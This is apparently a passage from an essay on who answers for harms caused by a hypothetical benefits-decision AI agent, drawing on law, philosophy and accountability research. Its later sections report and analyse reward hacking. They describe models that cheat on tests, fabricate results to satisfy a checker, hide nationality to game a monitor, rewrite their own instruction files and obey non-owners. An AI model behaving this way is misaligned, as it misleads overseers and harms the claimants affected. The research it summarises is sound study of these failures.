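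They also ran the calculation on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found unallocated responsibility in every group above the threshold and in none below it. The program computed the unallocated responsibility with the theorem's own formula, so this checks the mathematics and the code. They note that it is not evidence about real organisations, whose autonomy scores nobody has yet estimated.

### Which axiom does the law already give up?

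Even if the theorem were sound, it would matter only if we needed all four axioms at once, and compensation law does not use the foreseeability bound. Under strict liability (liability without fault), many courts still ask whether the company could have foreseen that kind of harm, but they do not reduce the payment according to how probable the harm was.

Under joint and several liability, when several parties cause a harm that cannot be divided, the victim can recover the full amount from any one of them, and that party can then try to recover part of it from the others. Suppose the roofer is owed 2,000 euros, a court puts 60% of the fault on the supplier and 40% on the agency, and the supplier is bankrupt. If each party owed only its own share, he would receive 800 euros. With joint and several liability, he receives 2,000 euros from the agency, which bears the loss if the supplier cannot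 repay its share.

Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this doctrine as evidence that the law requires completeness. It does ensure that the victim's loss is covered, but by making one party pay more than its share. Critics usually object that a rich defendant who was only slightly at fault may have to pay for everybody. That is a real drawback, but without the doctrine the roofer, who was not at fault at all, would bear the loss.

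When we assign blame, we should give up the completeness axiom, because shares of blame need not add up to the whole. If two people plan a murder together, each can be fully to blame, and neither's blame is halved because the other took part. Some harms are partly bad luck, and nobody needs to be blamed for that part. So we can keep something like the foreseeability requirement for blame and drop it for compensation. The theorem shows at most that we cannot use a single set of numbers for both.

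### Following the human choices

Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, starts from the choices people made instead of looking for a formula. His 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI* describes, divides an AI system's life into five layers. At the benefits office they would look like this:

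1. Objective: the supplier rewards decisions that still stand after a year, whether or not they were right.
2. Training and alignment: the supplier chooses the past cases, and may never compare the error rates for manual workers and everyone else.
3. Deployment: the head lets most refusals go out unread.
4. Use: somebody gives the system instructions or tries to manipulate it. The roofer only filled in a form honestly.
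5. Care after deployment: the tribunal starts to reverse refusals of manual workers, and the supplier and the agency either investigate or do not.

At each layer, Hilbert asks whose decision it was, whether it caused a foreseeable harm that a reasonable alternative could have reduced, and how the applicable law should divide responsibility for it. He does not expect precise percentages. Where several companies' contributions cannot be separated, he points to Superfund, the American law on cleaning up hazardous waste, under which one polluter can sometimes be held liable for the whole cleanup cost. Because victims can seldom see inside these systems, he suggests that when a foreseeable harm occurs, the company should have to show that it took adequate care.

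This is more useful to the roofer than a row of 1s because his lawyers can use it to work out what to ask and whom. The question about reasonable alternatives also covers what Chockler and Halpern leave out.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), which sets out a very similar framework, claims that the chain of human intention behind an AI system may stretch but never breaks, except when a system replaces its whole objective with one of its own. But someone who intends an agent to score well does not thereby intend it to refuse a roofer. Someone always chooses an objective, so the chain will always end at a person, even if nobody did anything wrong. Fault depends on Hilbert's question about foreseeable harm and reasonable alternatives. If the agent began to disclose diagnoses to claimants' employers, and careful people at every layer had no reason to expect it, tracing the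 chain would identify the people involved, but none of them would be to blame.

Training, deployment and use can be hard to separate. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers tried to make language-model agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines. The model's developer shaped each agent through training, and its owner shaped it through instruction files and permissions. But the agent could rewrite those files, and some agents obeyed people who were not their owners. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. When an agent's instructions change during conversations with strangers, an investigator needs a record of who changed what to separate deployment from use.

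Burgess (2026) argues in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that whoever receives an output is responsible for accepting it, because they are free to reject it. On this view, the company that runs a language model only offers text, the agent that acts on the text is responsible for doing so, and the agent's owner has the ultimate responsibility. The agency would therefore be more responsible than the supplier, because it could have rejected the agent's refusals but sent them all out.

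That rule is fair to the head, who had a real choice about the contract. It is less fair to a caseworker with two minutes for each file, and it would be absurd to apply it to the roofer, who is furthest downstream but can reject the agency's decision only by appealing. Burgess accepts that negligence elsewhere can shift blame, so a supplier that hid its test results would still be held responsible. His rule therefore differs from Hilbert's mainly in where the investigation starts.

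### The organisation as a responsible agent

Some approaches to dividing responsibility look for the individuals or companies that made particular choices. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can itself be responsible, and that saying so is more than shorthand for saying its members are. To be responsible, it must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and judge the options, and have enough control to choose between them.

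They support this with cases in which a group reaches a decision that most of its members reject. Suppose a board of three, rather than the head, decides whether refusals can go out unread. The members agree to allow it only if the agent's tests were adequate and appeals will catch the remaining errors, and they vote on the two points separately. Anna trusts only the tests, Ben trusts only the appeals, and Carla trusts both. Each point passes two to one, so the policy goes ahead even though Anna and Ben both think it is wrong.

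Anna and Ben can each say truthfully that they opposed the policy. Chockler and Halpern's formula would give each of the four yes votes a degree of responsibility of 1, which does not help much. List and Pettit would say that the agency made this decision through its procedure, and that blaming only individuals could leave some of the responsibility unassigned. An organisation may also know more than any of its staff. If one office at the agency records claimants' occupations and another records reversals, each employee may be unaware that the agent treats manual workers badly, but the agency can easily find out.

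Sparrow excluded weapons because they cannot feel pain. Anyone who excludes the benefits agent for the same reason has to explain why a company, which cannot feel pain either, is different. The agency can consider the tribunal's criticism, decide that its aims were wrong and change them. The benefits agent cannot revise its objective, so for now it does not meet List and Pettit's conditions, but their argument does not rule out a machine that could.

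Holding the agency responsible has two drawbacks. A fine would come out of public money and might leave less for claimants, and the individuals involved may escape blame. *Operational Agency* (2026) warns that corporate personhood can shield people from direct liability, and proposes using an AI system's goals, predictions and safety design as evidence of what the people behind it intended, could foresee and failed to do. List and Pettit hold that members remain responsible for how they designed the organisation and for what they do in its name, so blaming the agency need not spare an agency head who ignored a test report.

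Weinstock and two colleagues at Harvard take a similar view of simple cases. They compare a low-risk chatbot such as MyCity to a Pomeranian, and would leave the public body that owns it responsible for correcting its mistakes and compensating anyone it harmed. The AI agent at the benefits office has, in a sense, two owners. The supplier has the training cases and the agency has the appeal records, and it may take both to show that the AI agent fails manual workers. Treating each organisation as a single agent reduces the number of potentially responsible parties from a few dozen to two, but either can still say that the other had the missing evidence. Joint and several liability would give both a reason to share their evidence, since neither could be sure that the other would pay.

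## Should people be judged by results or by how they decided?

Liability rules can settle who pays the roofer, but not whether the head's superiors should discipline her. Her superiors know that the agent failed him, but she did not know it would when she signed the contract. Suppose the head of a second agency also left the test report unread when she bought a different agent, and that agent turned out to be excellent. Only the first head is likely to lose her job, although both made the same careless choice.

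### Moral luck

In *Moral Luck*, Nagel (1979) used the title phrase for cases in which we judge someone for what she does even though an important part of it depends on factors outside her control. Pomona College's *Can it ever be a matter of luck* gives the example of two equally negligent drivers, only one of whom hits a child. Nagel starts from Kant, who held that a good will keeps its full worth even if bad luck stops it from achieving anything. Kant would presumably have said that luck doesn't make a bad will any better or worse either, in which case the two drivers are equally to blame, and so are the two heads.

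Judging people by how they decided fits the control condition, but it is hard to do consistently because luck affects much more than results. Nagel also lists luck in the circumstances people face, in their characters and in the causes of their actions. A deputy who would also have ignored the test report if she had been promoted escapes blame only because somebody else got the job. If we refuse to count anything that depends on luck, we end up close to Galen Strawson's conclusion that nobody is ultimately responsible.

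The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* describes a story by Bernard Williams, who coined the phrase, about a man who leaves his family to pursue his art. The story is loosely based on the painter Paul Gauguin. Williams argued that whether such a choice is rationally justified depends partly on luck, since the man cannot know when he leaves whether he will succeed. He concluded that either moral value is sometimes a matter of luck too, or it is not the supreme kind of value.

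Williams also discussed a lorry driver who kills a child despite driving with perfect care. The driver is not to blame, but we would think it odd if he felt no worse about the death than a bystander did. Susan Wolf thinks that outsiders should blame equally negligent people equally, but that the one who did the damage should accept a special connection with it. That seems about right for the benefits office. The two heads deserve the same blame for ignoring the report, but only the first owes a claimant an explanation, an apology and his arrears, though this doesn't make her the worse official.

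### Outcome bias

Reasonable people disagree about whether blame should depend on results. It is much harder to defend letting results affect our judgment of whether someone decided well given what she knew, because a later result cannot change what she knew. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested whether people let results affect that judgment.

In the first of five experiments on how outcomes affect judgments of decisions, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. Students rated this same decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died from it.

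A student might suspect that the physician knew more than the story mentioned, or operated clumsily. A later experiment ruled out both possibilities by stating that the physician had no further information and that someone else would operate. It also excluded ratings from anyone who thought the outcome should count. The bias remained, with participants rating the physician as more competent after a success in about 27% of the paired cases and less competent in 11%. The two ratings were equal in the remaining 62%.

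The last experiment compared a bad decision that won with a good decision that lost. Participants imagined that a fellow student was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that each of them would win 20 dollars if the card drawn was red. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. The student chose the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching was sensible if the first card was black but a mistake if it was red, because a red card was evidence that the unknown deck contained plenty of reds. Yet when the student won both times, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them again and 1 became less willing. When the student lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

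Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a larger gap than in the 1988 study. Some of that gap may be reasonable, since participants in 2023 were not told that the physician had no other information. Most participants also thought the outcome should count. Only 44 said that it definitely or probably should not, and even their ratings averaged 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a death. So telling a disciplinary panel to ignore the result will probably not be enough, because some members will disagree with the instruction and others will fail to follow it.

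Outcome bias can also lead people to punish diligence. Brazel and colleagues found in 2016 that senior auditors marked down junior staff who investigated a suspicious figure and found nothing wrong, and rewarded those whose suspicions proved correct. A caseworker who spends a morning checking a doubtful refusal and then confirms it might well be marked down too, even though her employer wants her to check and she can't know beforehand what she will find.

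### When a bad result is evidence of carelessness

Baron and Hershey accept that results can be fair evidence when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. The question is how strong the evidence is. Suppose that 1,000 careful people and 1,000 careless people each oversee a learned system, and that the yearly chance of a serious harm is 2% for the careful and 6% for the careless. In one year, we should expect 20 careful overseers and 60 careless ones to have a harm. If their employers punish everyone who has one, a quarter of those they punish were careful:

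20 / (20 + 60) = 0.25

Meanwhile, 940 of the 1,000 careless overseers go unpunished that year. Waiting longer would catch more of them, but slowly. Over ten years, about 46% of the careless overseers and 18% of the careful ones would have at least one harm on their record, so more than half of the careless would still have a clean one.

Checking how people work can catch more careless overseers than judging them by harm alone, and careful people can make up a smaller share of the suspects. Suppose there are 1,000 careless and 1,000 careful overseers, and inspectors find skipped checks in the files of 80% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones. Inspecting everybody would identify 800 careless overseers and wrongly suspect 100 careful ones, who would make up 11% of the suspects, compared with 25% when people are judged by harm alone. Inspection also helps after a harm. The harm alone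 raises the probability that an overseer was careless from 50% to 75%, but if her files are in order, the probability falls to 40%. These figures assume that the files show what overseers actually did, which somebody would have to verify.

A harm is a good reason to open an investigation. But employers who investigate only after a harm will miss most careless overseers, so they also need to inspect some overseers whose systems have caused no trouble.

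Results are much better evidence when there are many of them. Suppose two caseworkers each decide 1,000 similar claims a year, and a tribunal would reverse 2% of the careful one's decisions and 6% of the careless one's, or about 20 and 60 reversals. If a supervisor classifies anyone with more than 37 reversals as careless, chance will cause fewer than 1 in 1,000 caseworkers of either kind to be misclassified. These rates are the same as for the serious harms, but each caseworker produces 1,000 results a year, while each overseer produces only one. The supervisor still has to make sure that the careful caseworker did not receive all the difficult files.

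### Why laboratory studies favoured process

How people expect to be judged may also affect how well they decide. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments that mostly favour process accountability, which means being judged on how one decided. People who expected to explain how they had decided were less inclined to put more money into a failing project, gave probabilities that better matched how often things happened, and searched for information more thoroughly. One explanation is that outcome accountability, which researchers have compared to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, raises stress without offering guidance.

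Patil and colleagues think two features of these experiments may have made process accountability look more effective than it is. First, participants usually didn't know which methods their judges approved of, so they had to think broadly enough to satisfy anyone. Employees in a real office know the approved procedure and can protect themselves by following it even where it works badly. Second, the experimenters often promised the process group an interview about their reasoning, which suggests that their views mattered, while they offered some outcome groups only a bonus for right answers. This more respectful treatment might explain part of the difference between the groups.

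The benefit of process accountability also depends on the type of task. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) ran three studies in which people made judgements from several cues. In simple tasks, where each cue added a fixed amount to the answer, process accountability consistently led to better judgements than outcome accountability. This advantage did not appear in complex tasks, where the effect of one cue depended on another. De Langhe and colleagues explain that having to justify a method improves step-by-step analysis but does not change how people judge a case by its resemblance to cases they remember. Patil and colleagues report the same work as showing that outcome accountability improved performance on complex tasks, a stronger claim than de Langhe and colleagues make in their own summary.

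Disability claims involve both simple and complex tasks. Adding up points for separate impairments is simple, but deciding whether someone can work is more complex because it depends on their job. A damaged spine matters much more to a roofer than to a translator. Process accountability might therefore help a caseworker add up the points but do little to improve their judgement of whether the roofer can work.

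### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Most of these experiments lasted a single session and used tasks whose answers the experimenters already knew. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a much longer one. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people forecast world events, such as whether the World Health Organization would confirm a case of Ebola in the European Union by a certain date. They could revise their forecasts on each of the 137 questions until it closed.

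Everyone in the main experiment received the same training in good forecasting practice. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned them to one of three standards of accountability. The outcome group was judged only on accuracy. The process group received monthly scores. Half of each score was based on diligence, such as how often they updated their forecasts, and half on how useful other forecasters found their written reasons. For the hybrid group, accuracy and process counted equally.

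The measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 for the option that occurred and 0 for the others. If someone gives option A a 75% chance and option B a 25% chance, and A happens, her score is:

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

A perfect forecast scores 0 and a fully confident wrong one scores 2. On a question with two options, someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

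Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages, with lower scores being better. The process group scored 0.330, the hybrid group 0.297 and the outcome group 0.277. On two-option questions, a forecaster who always gave the correct option a probability of about 59% would score 0.330, and one who always gave it about 63% would score 0.277. The gain is modest, but the outcome group's lead over the process group grew during the tournament. Among individuals the difference was smaller, and with another measure of error it was not statistically significant.

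Process accountability spread knowledge more effectively. Readers revised their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing a process forecaster's reasons, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. The revisions improved accuracy 85% of the time and helped about as much whichever group the reasons came from. In an office where staff learn from each other's files, the extra explanation could be worth a small loss in individual accuracy.

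The comparison with people who were not accountable at all is weaker. They scored 0.411, while a comparable outcome group scored 0.282, but Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not randomly assign people to the control condition. The controls also had no training and no feedback on their forecasts. Training is unlikely to explain the gap, since an untrained outcome group elsewhere in the tournament scored 0.269, but the lack of feedback alone could account for much of it.

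The main result also does not show that outcome accountability is generally better, because the study measured accuracy and had told only the outcome and hybrid groups to aim for it. A different process score might have worked better. Chang and colleagues chose measures of diligence that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, but people can update their forecasts often and write persuasively without becoming more accurate.

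### Which standard suits which task

*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), which discusses intelligence agencies, points out that people can game both standards. Managers at the food company Heinz, who received a bonus only if earnings rose each year, changed the timing of shipments and paid early for services to make earnings look steady. Analysts judged by accuracy could take on easy questions or reclassify their mistakes as "almost right". Analysts judged by how they reach their conclusions may focus on looking rigorous, and colleagues may approve each other's reports as a favour.

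The choice therefore depends on the task:

| Feature of the task | Favours judging by results | Favours judging by process |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Arrives soon, after most decisions | Takes years, or arrives only if someone complains |
| Luck | Averages out over many similar decisions | Can determine the result of a single decision |
| Good practice | Nobody yet knows what works best | Reliable methods exist, and others can check their use |
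| Serious failures | Frequent enough to count | Too rare to count before someone gets hurt |

The tournament mainly supports the left-hand column, because it had frequent questions, clear answers and regular feedback. None of the experiments here tested rare disasters. The argument about those rests on calculations like the one using 2% and 6%.

Tetlock and Mellers use a simple model of pay to show why luck matters. An employee's output y is her effort a plus luck e, and her wage w is a salary s plus a bonus at rate b:

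y = a + e and w = s + b × y

Under pure process accountability, results do not affect pay. Suppose instead that a caseworker earns 50 euros for each decision that survives appeal. If luck adds or removes 30 such decisions in a typical year, it raises or lowers her pay by 1,500 euros. The more her results depend on luck, the more she will prefer a fixed salary. Her employer's best choice is less obvious, since it wants to reward skill but may also want to pass the risk on to her.

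Employers can judge people by their results while setting limits on how they decide. Some banks reward traders for profits made within a risk limit, and may dismiss a trader who breaks the limit even if doing so makes a lot of money. The benefits office could likewise reward accurate decisions but treat refusing a claim without reading the medical report as misconduct, even if the refusal turns out to be correct.

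### Judging people who oversee learned systems

The caseworker who reviews the agent's doubtful files makes enough decisions for her results to be informative, but appeals reveal only some of her mistakes. A claimant she wrongly refuses may appeal, but one she wrongly pays never will. She can get a perfect score by overturning every refusal if the office judges her by how often her decisions are reversed on appeal, or by confirming every refusal if it judges her by money saved.

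Tetlock and Mellers illustrate this problem with three forecasters who are equally good at telling a real threat from a false one but differ in how much evidence they require before raising the alarm. Accountability can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, unless it gives people better information or improves how they use it. The office could measure the caseworker's skill more fairly if a second expert, who did not know her decisions, reviewed a random sample of her files, including the claims she granted. It would also have to decide, and tell her, how many wrongful payments it will accept to avoid one wrongful refusal.

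The head makes very few decisions of this size, and one purchase can affect thousands of people for years. Her superiors should mostly judge her by process: whether she read the test report, asked for the error rates of different occupations and arranged for someone to check the refusals that went out unread. They can ask all this before anything goes wrong, and they should ask the lucky head of the second agency too. (Developers face a related choice when they train a model, since they can reward its steps instead of its results.)

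Process accountability depends on knowing what a good process is, and agencies have had little time to learn how best to oversee learned systems. A checklist written today may include steps that achieve nothing and omit one that would have prevented a wrongful refusal. If fifty agencies use similar agents and half of them check a random sample of refusals, an auditor can compare the two groups' rates of wrongful refusal after a year and change the checklist accordingly. Results would then determine which steps agency heads must take, and each head would be accountable for taking them.

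## What happens to accountability when a system is trained on results?

So far the supplier has trained the benefits agent on results alone, giving it +1 for a decision that stands and −1 for one that the tribunal reverses. Like a caseworker judged by reversals, the agent could earn the maximum score by granting every claim. Suppose the supplier notices this and changes the scores to +1 for a refusal that stands, −2 for a refusal that the tribunal reverses, and 0 for a grant. The new scores look cautious, since one reversed refusal cancels out two that stand.

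### A policy that nobody wrote

Assume that every eligible claimant who appeals wins. If an eligible person appeals with probability p, the average score for refusing that person is:

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−2) = 1 − 3p

Granting a claim earns the agent 0. Refusing one earns it −0.8 on average when the person belongs to a group that appeals 60% of the time, so training pushes the agent towards granting that group's claims. For people who appeal 10% of the time, refusing earns +0.7 on average, so training pushes the agent towards refusing them. Refusing earns more than granting whenever the chance of an appeal is below one in three, however obvious the person's entitlement is.

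The agent can learn this without any concept of an appeal. Refusals score well for people whose files share certain features, which may include severe depression, no fixed address or poor written English. After enough updates, the agent refuses files like these. No engineer at the supplier wrote such a rule, and most would probably be appalled by it.

Of 1,000 eligible people refused in the second group, 100 appeal and win. The other 900 refusals are just as wrong, but they are never overturned. If the agent also correctly refuses 4,000 ineligible people, the head sees that the tribunal has overturned 100 refusals out of 5,000, or 2%, when 20% were wrong. If the same 1,000 mistakes had affected people who appeal 60% of the time, the overturn rate would have been 12%. So the agency's overturn rate can fall just because the errors have moved to people who are less likely to appeal.

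A bigger penalty only partly solves the problem. If the penalty for an overturned refusal were 9 points, the agent would gain by refusing an eligible person only when the chance of an appeal was below 10%, but it would still gain by refusing anyone too ill to appeal. It would also start granting weak claims from people who appeal readily. Suppose a claimant has a 20% chance of being eligible and, if eligible, a 60% chance of appealing. The tribunal would overturn a refusal with probability 0.12, so refusing would score 0.88 − 0.12 × 9 = −0.2 on average, and the agent would score higher by granting the claim, even though the claimant is probably not eligible.

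In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to earn approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others properly. An inspector who sampled a few conversations at random would probably have seen nothing wrong.

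### Who answers for the reward?

The engineer who chose the scores could have done this calculation in a few minutes. She needed to know only that some eligible people seldom appeal, which anyone who works with benefit claims could have told her. She could also work out from it which kind of claimant the agent would wrongly refuse, and why, whereas the head in the earlier case knew that 3 in 100 valid claims would fail but not whose. If she did the calculation and went ahead, she meets even a strict version of the knowledge condition. If she never did it, she surely should have, because the system decides who gets disability benefit.

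The head may never have seen the scores, but she accepted a 2% overturn rate as evidence that the agent worked well. She could have asked about the refusals that nobody had contested without knowing any mathematics. If an expert had chosen 20 of the refusals at random and decided them again, the chance of finding at least one wrong would have been about 99%.

Both should therefore answer, the engineer for a reward that taught the agent to refuse people who stay silent, and the head for relying on a figure that could not reveal this pattern. If the head's contract promised the supplier a bonus for a low overturn rate, she also helped choose the objective. If the supplier concealed the scores, it deserves more of the blame, though the head could still have checked a sample.

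Even if tribunal rulings were the only results on record, the supplier could have paid experts to decide a random sample of old claims again and trained the agent only on those. Refusing an eligible person would then score −2 whether or not they would have appealed. This would cost money and leave fewer cases to learn from, so a supplier could reasonably hesitate to do this for a system that recommends films.

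### Neglecting what nobody measures

Economists described the general problem long before anyone trained a benefits agent. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) offers an explanation of why employers may pay a fixed wage even when they have good, objective measures of output. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) recounts their example of a teacher. If her pay depends on test scores, she will spend more time preparing pupils for tests and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, but a fixed salary removes that incentive.

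*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* applies the lesson to artificial intelligence. A designer may think of fetching coffee as one task when it is two, fetching the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. At the benefits office, deciding cases correctly also looks like one task, but it includes cases where people appeal and cases where they don't, and the reward measures only whether the first kind are decided correctly.

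Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn this into a formula for trained agents. Let w be how much a quality matters to the designer and r how much the reward pays for it. Let λ, a number between 0 and 1, be how far the score drives the agent's behaviour instead of the designer's real aims. The agent then behaves as if the quality had this weight:

λr + (1 − λ)w if the reward measures it, and (1 − λ)w if it does not

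Suppose both kinds of correct decision matter equally (w = 1), the reward is 1 for the measured kind, and λ is 0.8. The agent then gives the measured kind a weight of 1 and the unmeasured kind a weight of 0.2. If quality rises with the square root of effort, the agent will devote about 4% of its effort to the unmeasured kind, whereas the designer would want half.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured objective in a way its designers did not want. Wang and Huang call it an equilibrium rather than a correctable bug, and say that designers can calculate the distortion before releasing a system. Their theorem does not show that the distortion will be large, and designers can calculate it only for qualities they have thought to list. But it does make surprise a weaker excuse, because a supplier that knowingly leaves a quality out of the reward should expect the agent to neglect it.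 Since every reward leaves something out, however, nobody deserves blame merely for choosing an imperfect one.

### Rewarding steps instead of results

The supplier can reward its agent for how it works instead of for its results, even though it cannot put the agent on a fixed salary. In 2022 the research organisation Ought argued for building AI systems this way. In a process-based system, people divide a task into steps they understand and supervise each one, whereas in an outcome-based system they supervise only the final result and adjust everything else to improve it. Ought gave the James Webb Space Telescope as an example of trust in a process. Engineers expected the telescope to work because they understood its parts and its plan, not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed.

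Ought gave two main reasons for supervising a system's steps rather than its results. First, results are often unavailable for questions that take years to settle, such as the long-term effects of a policy. The forecasters who did slightly better when judged on accuracy had questions that closed with a known answer, but most refused claims never get one. Second, a capable system will eventually game any measure of results. At the benefits office, the steps might be to list the evidence, request what is missing, state the legal test and apply it to the claimant. An expert could grade each step without waiting to see who appeals.

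Researchers tried step-by-step feedback early on in mathematics, where a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning and a marker can check each line. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared it with feedback on final answers, using word problems, and Hunter Lightman and colleagues studied it further in 2023. It is much harder to mark whether an official gave a surgeon's letter enough weight than to mark a line of algebra, which is either valid or not.

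Ought also admitted that developers can nearly always do better on any single measure by adjusting the whole system for it. This destroys the separate meaning of the steps. Ought hoped that a process-based system might reject such changes, but a reader objected that its owners would be under strong pressure to make them anyway. For example, an agency that has promised its minister a lower overturn rate would face that pressure.

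### MONA

Marking each step is not enough if training also credits the step with what it leads to. Suppose the agent writes to a claimant before deciding, and a cold, confusing letter cuts the chance of an appeal from 60% to 10%. The agent can now get a reward of 0.7 by refusing the claim, whereas before the best it could get was 0, by granting it. Ordinary reinforcement learning (training on reward) credits the letter with that gain. A reviewer may find the letter only a little stiff and mark it down only slightly.

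Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking, because it takes at least two steps that would not earn the reward separately. Their method is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It changes what training tries to increase at each step:

- Ordinary training: the immediate reward plus all expected later rewards.
- MONA: the immediate reward plus an overseer's approval.

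The overseer rates a step by how useful it seems likely to be, without seeing what it led to. The letter then scores well only if the overseer thinks it is a good letter. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer can recognise as sensible.

One of the three experiments in *MONA* resembles the benefits office. A language model read invented loan applications, rewrote each one without the applicant's nationality, and then decided from the rewritten text alone whether to accept the application. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an otherwise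 identical English teacher's with suspicion. When the researchers swapped nationalities, its performance fell sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality. The swap did not affect the model trained with MONA.

In another experiment, a model wrote its own tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs, which the researchers confirmed with tests it had not seen. The third experiment used a simple grid on which an agent could block a camera and score twice. Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that, in the original data, an agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs after ordinary training and in none after MONA.

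These results depend on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the loan model finish each case and used the result as the approval, the hidden nationality information returned. Heath replaced the perfect overseer on the grid with one that had learned from examples. His best agent never blocked the camera, but it did what it was meant to in only 11.9% of runs, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. This was a small pilot with little training, so longer training might narrow the gap.

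MONA does not prevent a hack that takes a single step. If the overseer approves of refusing people with untidy files, the agent will learn to refuse them. MONA also does not show why the agent proposed a step, or whether its stated reasons can be trusted. An overseer who approves a request for a second scan has judged the request, not the reasoning behind it, and an agent trained to win approval has an incentive to make its proposals look better than they are.

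The method may also make agents less capable. An agent that has worked on a complicated claim for a week may have a good reason for an odd request, but an overseer who has not done that work will probably mark it down, and she might have to repeat most of it to judge the request properly. Farquhar and colleagues accept that capability may be lost in this way, and give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which experts took for a blunder until it turned out to be brilliant. In January 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and advised developers to try closer monitoring first. For a benefits office, the loss of capability seems acceptable, because the agency should not send out a refusal that no expert can understand.

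### How often do trained models reward-hack?

Real language models also exploit their scores, as the invented benefits agent does, at rates that vary widely with the test. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered programming tests to contradict the written instructions and told each model to follow the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, cheated on 76% of a set of tasks from large software projects and on 2.9% of a set of short puzzles. Neither figure measures how often the model cheats in ordinary use, because honest work could not pass any of these tests.

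*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested models on tasks they could complete honestly. When asked to build and test a statistical predictor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program, which checked only for three numbers and a file, then made up plausible numbers and submitted an empty file. Across 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for R1-Zero. Every model's rate rose on harder versions of the tasks, reaching 1.8% and 1.2% for the two Claude models. An agency should therefore not assume that an agent that behaved well on simple claims will also behave well on complicated ones.

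Thaman also compared R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which was trained from the same base model but learned mainly from examples in its later training. V3's hacking rate was 0.6%. The large gap fits the view that training on reward encourages hacking, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, calls the comparison suggestive and warns against pooling rates from different studies.

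Short tests may miss hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five newer models on series of text games, letting them remember the earlier games in each series. Two models never hacked. The other three often began only after several games, and a model that had hacked once was much more likely to do so again.

Some fairly simple changes reduced hacking a great deal:

| Change | Where | Before | After |
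|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to stop and report faulty tests | GPT-5 on short puzzles (Zhong and colleagues) | 92% | 1% |
| Letting the model stop and call for a human | GPT-5 on large software projects (Zhong and colleagues) | 54% | 9% |
| Protecting the scoring files and checking each step | Average of 13 models (Thaman) | 6.5% | 0.8% |

The changes did not work equally well for every model. Under the same strict instructions, OpenAI's o3 still cheated on 33% of the puzzles, and the option to call a human was much less effective for Claude Opus 4.1. Thaman's protections lowered the task completion rate only from 83.2% to 82.8%. A supplier that left out precautions with so small an effect on task completion would find it difficult to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

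They would not make up for a bad reward in the benefits agent, however. Suppose the supplier let the agent pass any claim to the caseworker for a score of 0. Refusing an eligible person who seldom appeals would still earn 0.7 on average, so training would teach the agent not to pass on claims from the people who most need a caseworker to see them.

Reward hacking can also affect how a model behaves outside the task where it learned to hack. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that models which learned to hack became more misaligned in general, meaning that they behaved in other ways their developers did not intend, while models that never learned to hack did not. The increase was small when the training instructions presented the hacking as acceptable. Using invented documents to teach models that hacking was acceptable did not protect them, although they stated this belief when asked. A few years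 ago, an engineer choosing a reward could hardly have foreseen such effects, but a supplier that ignores them now has less of an excuse.

### When responsibility moves to the objective

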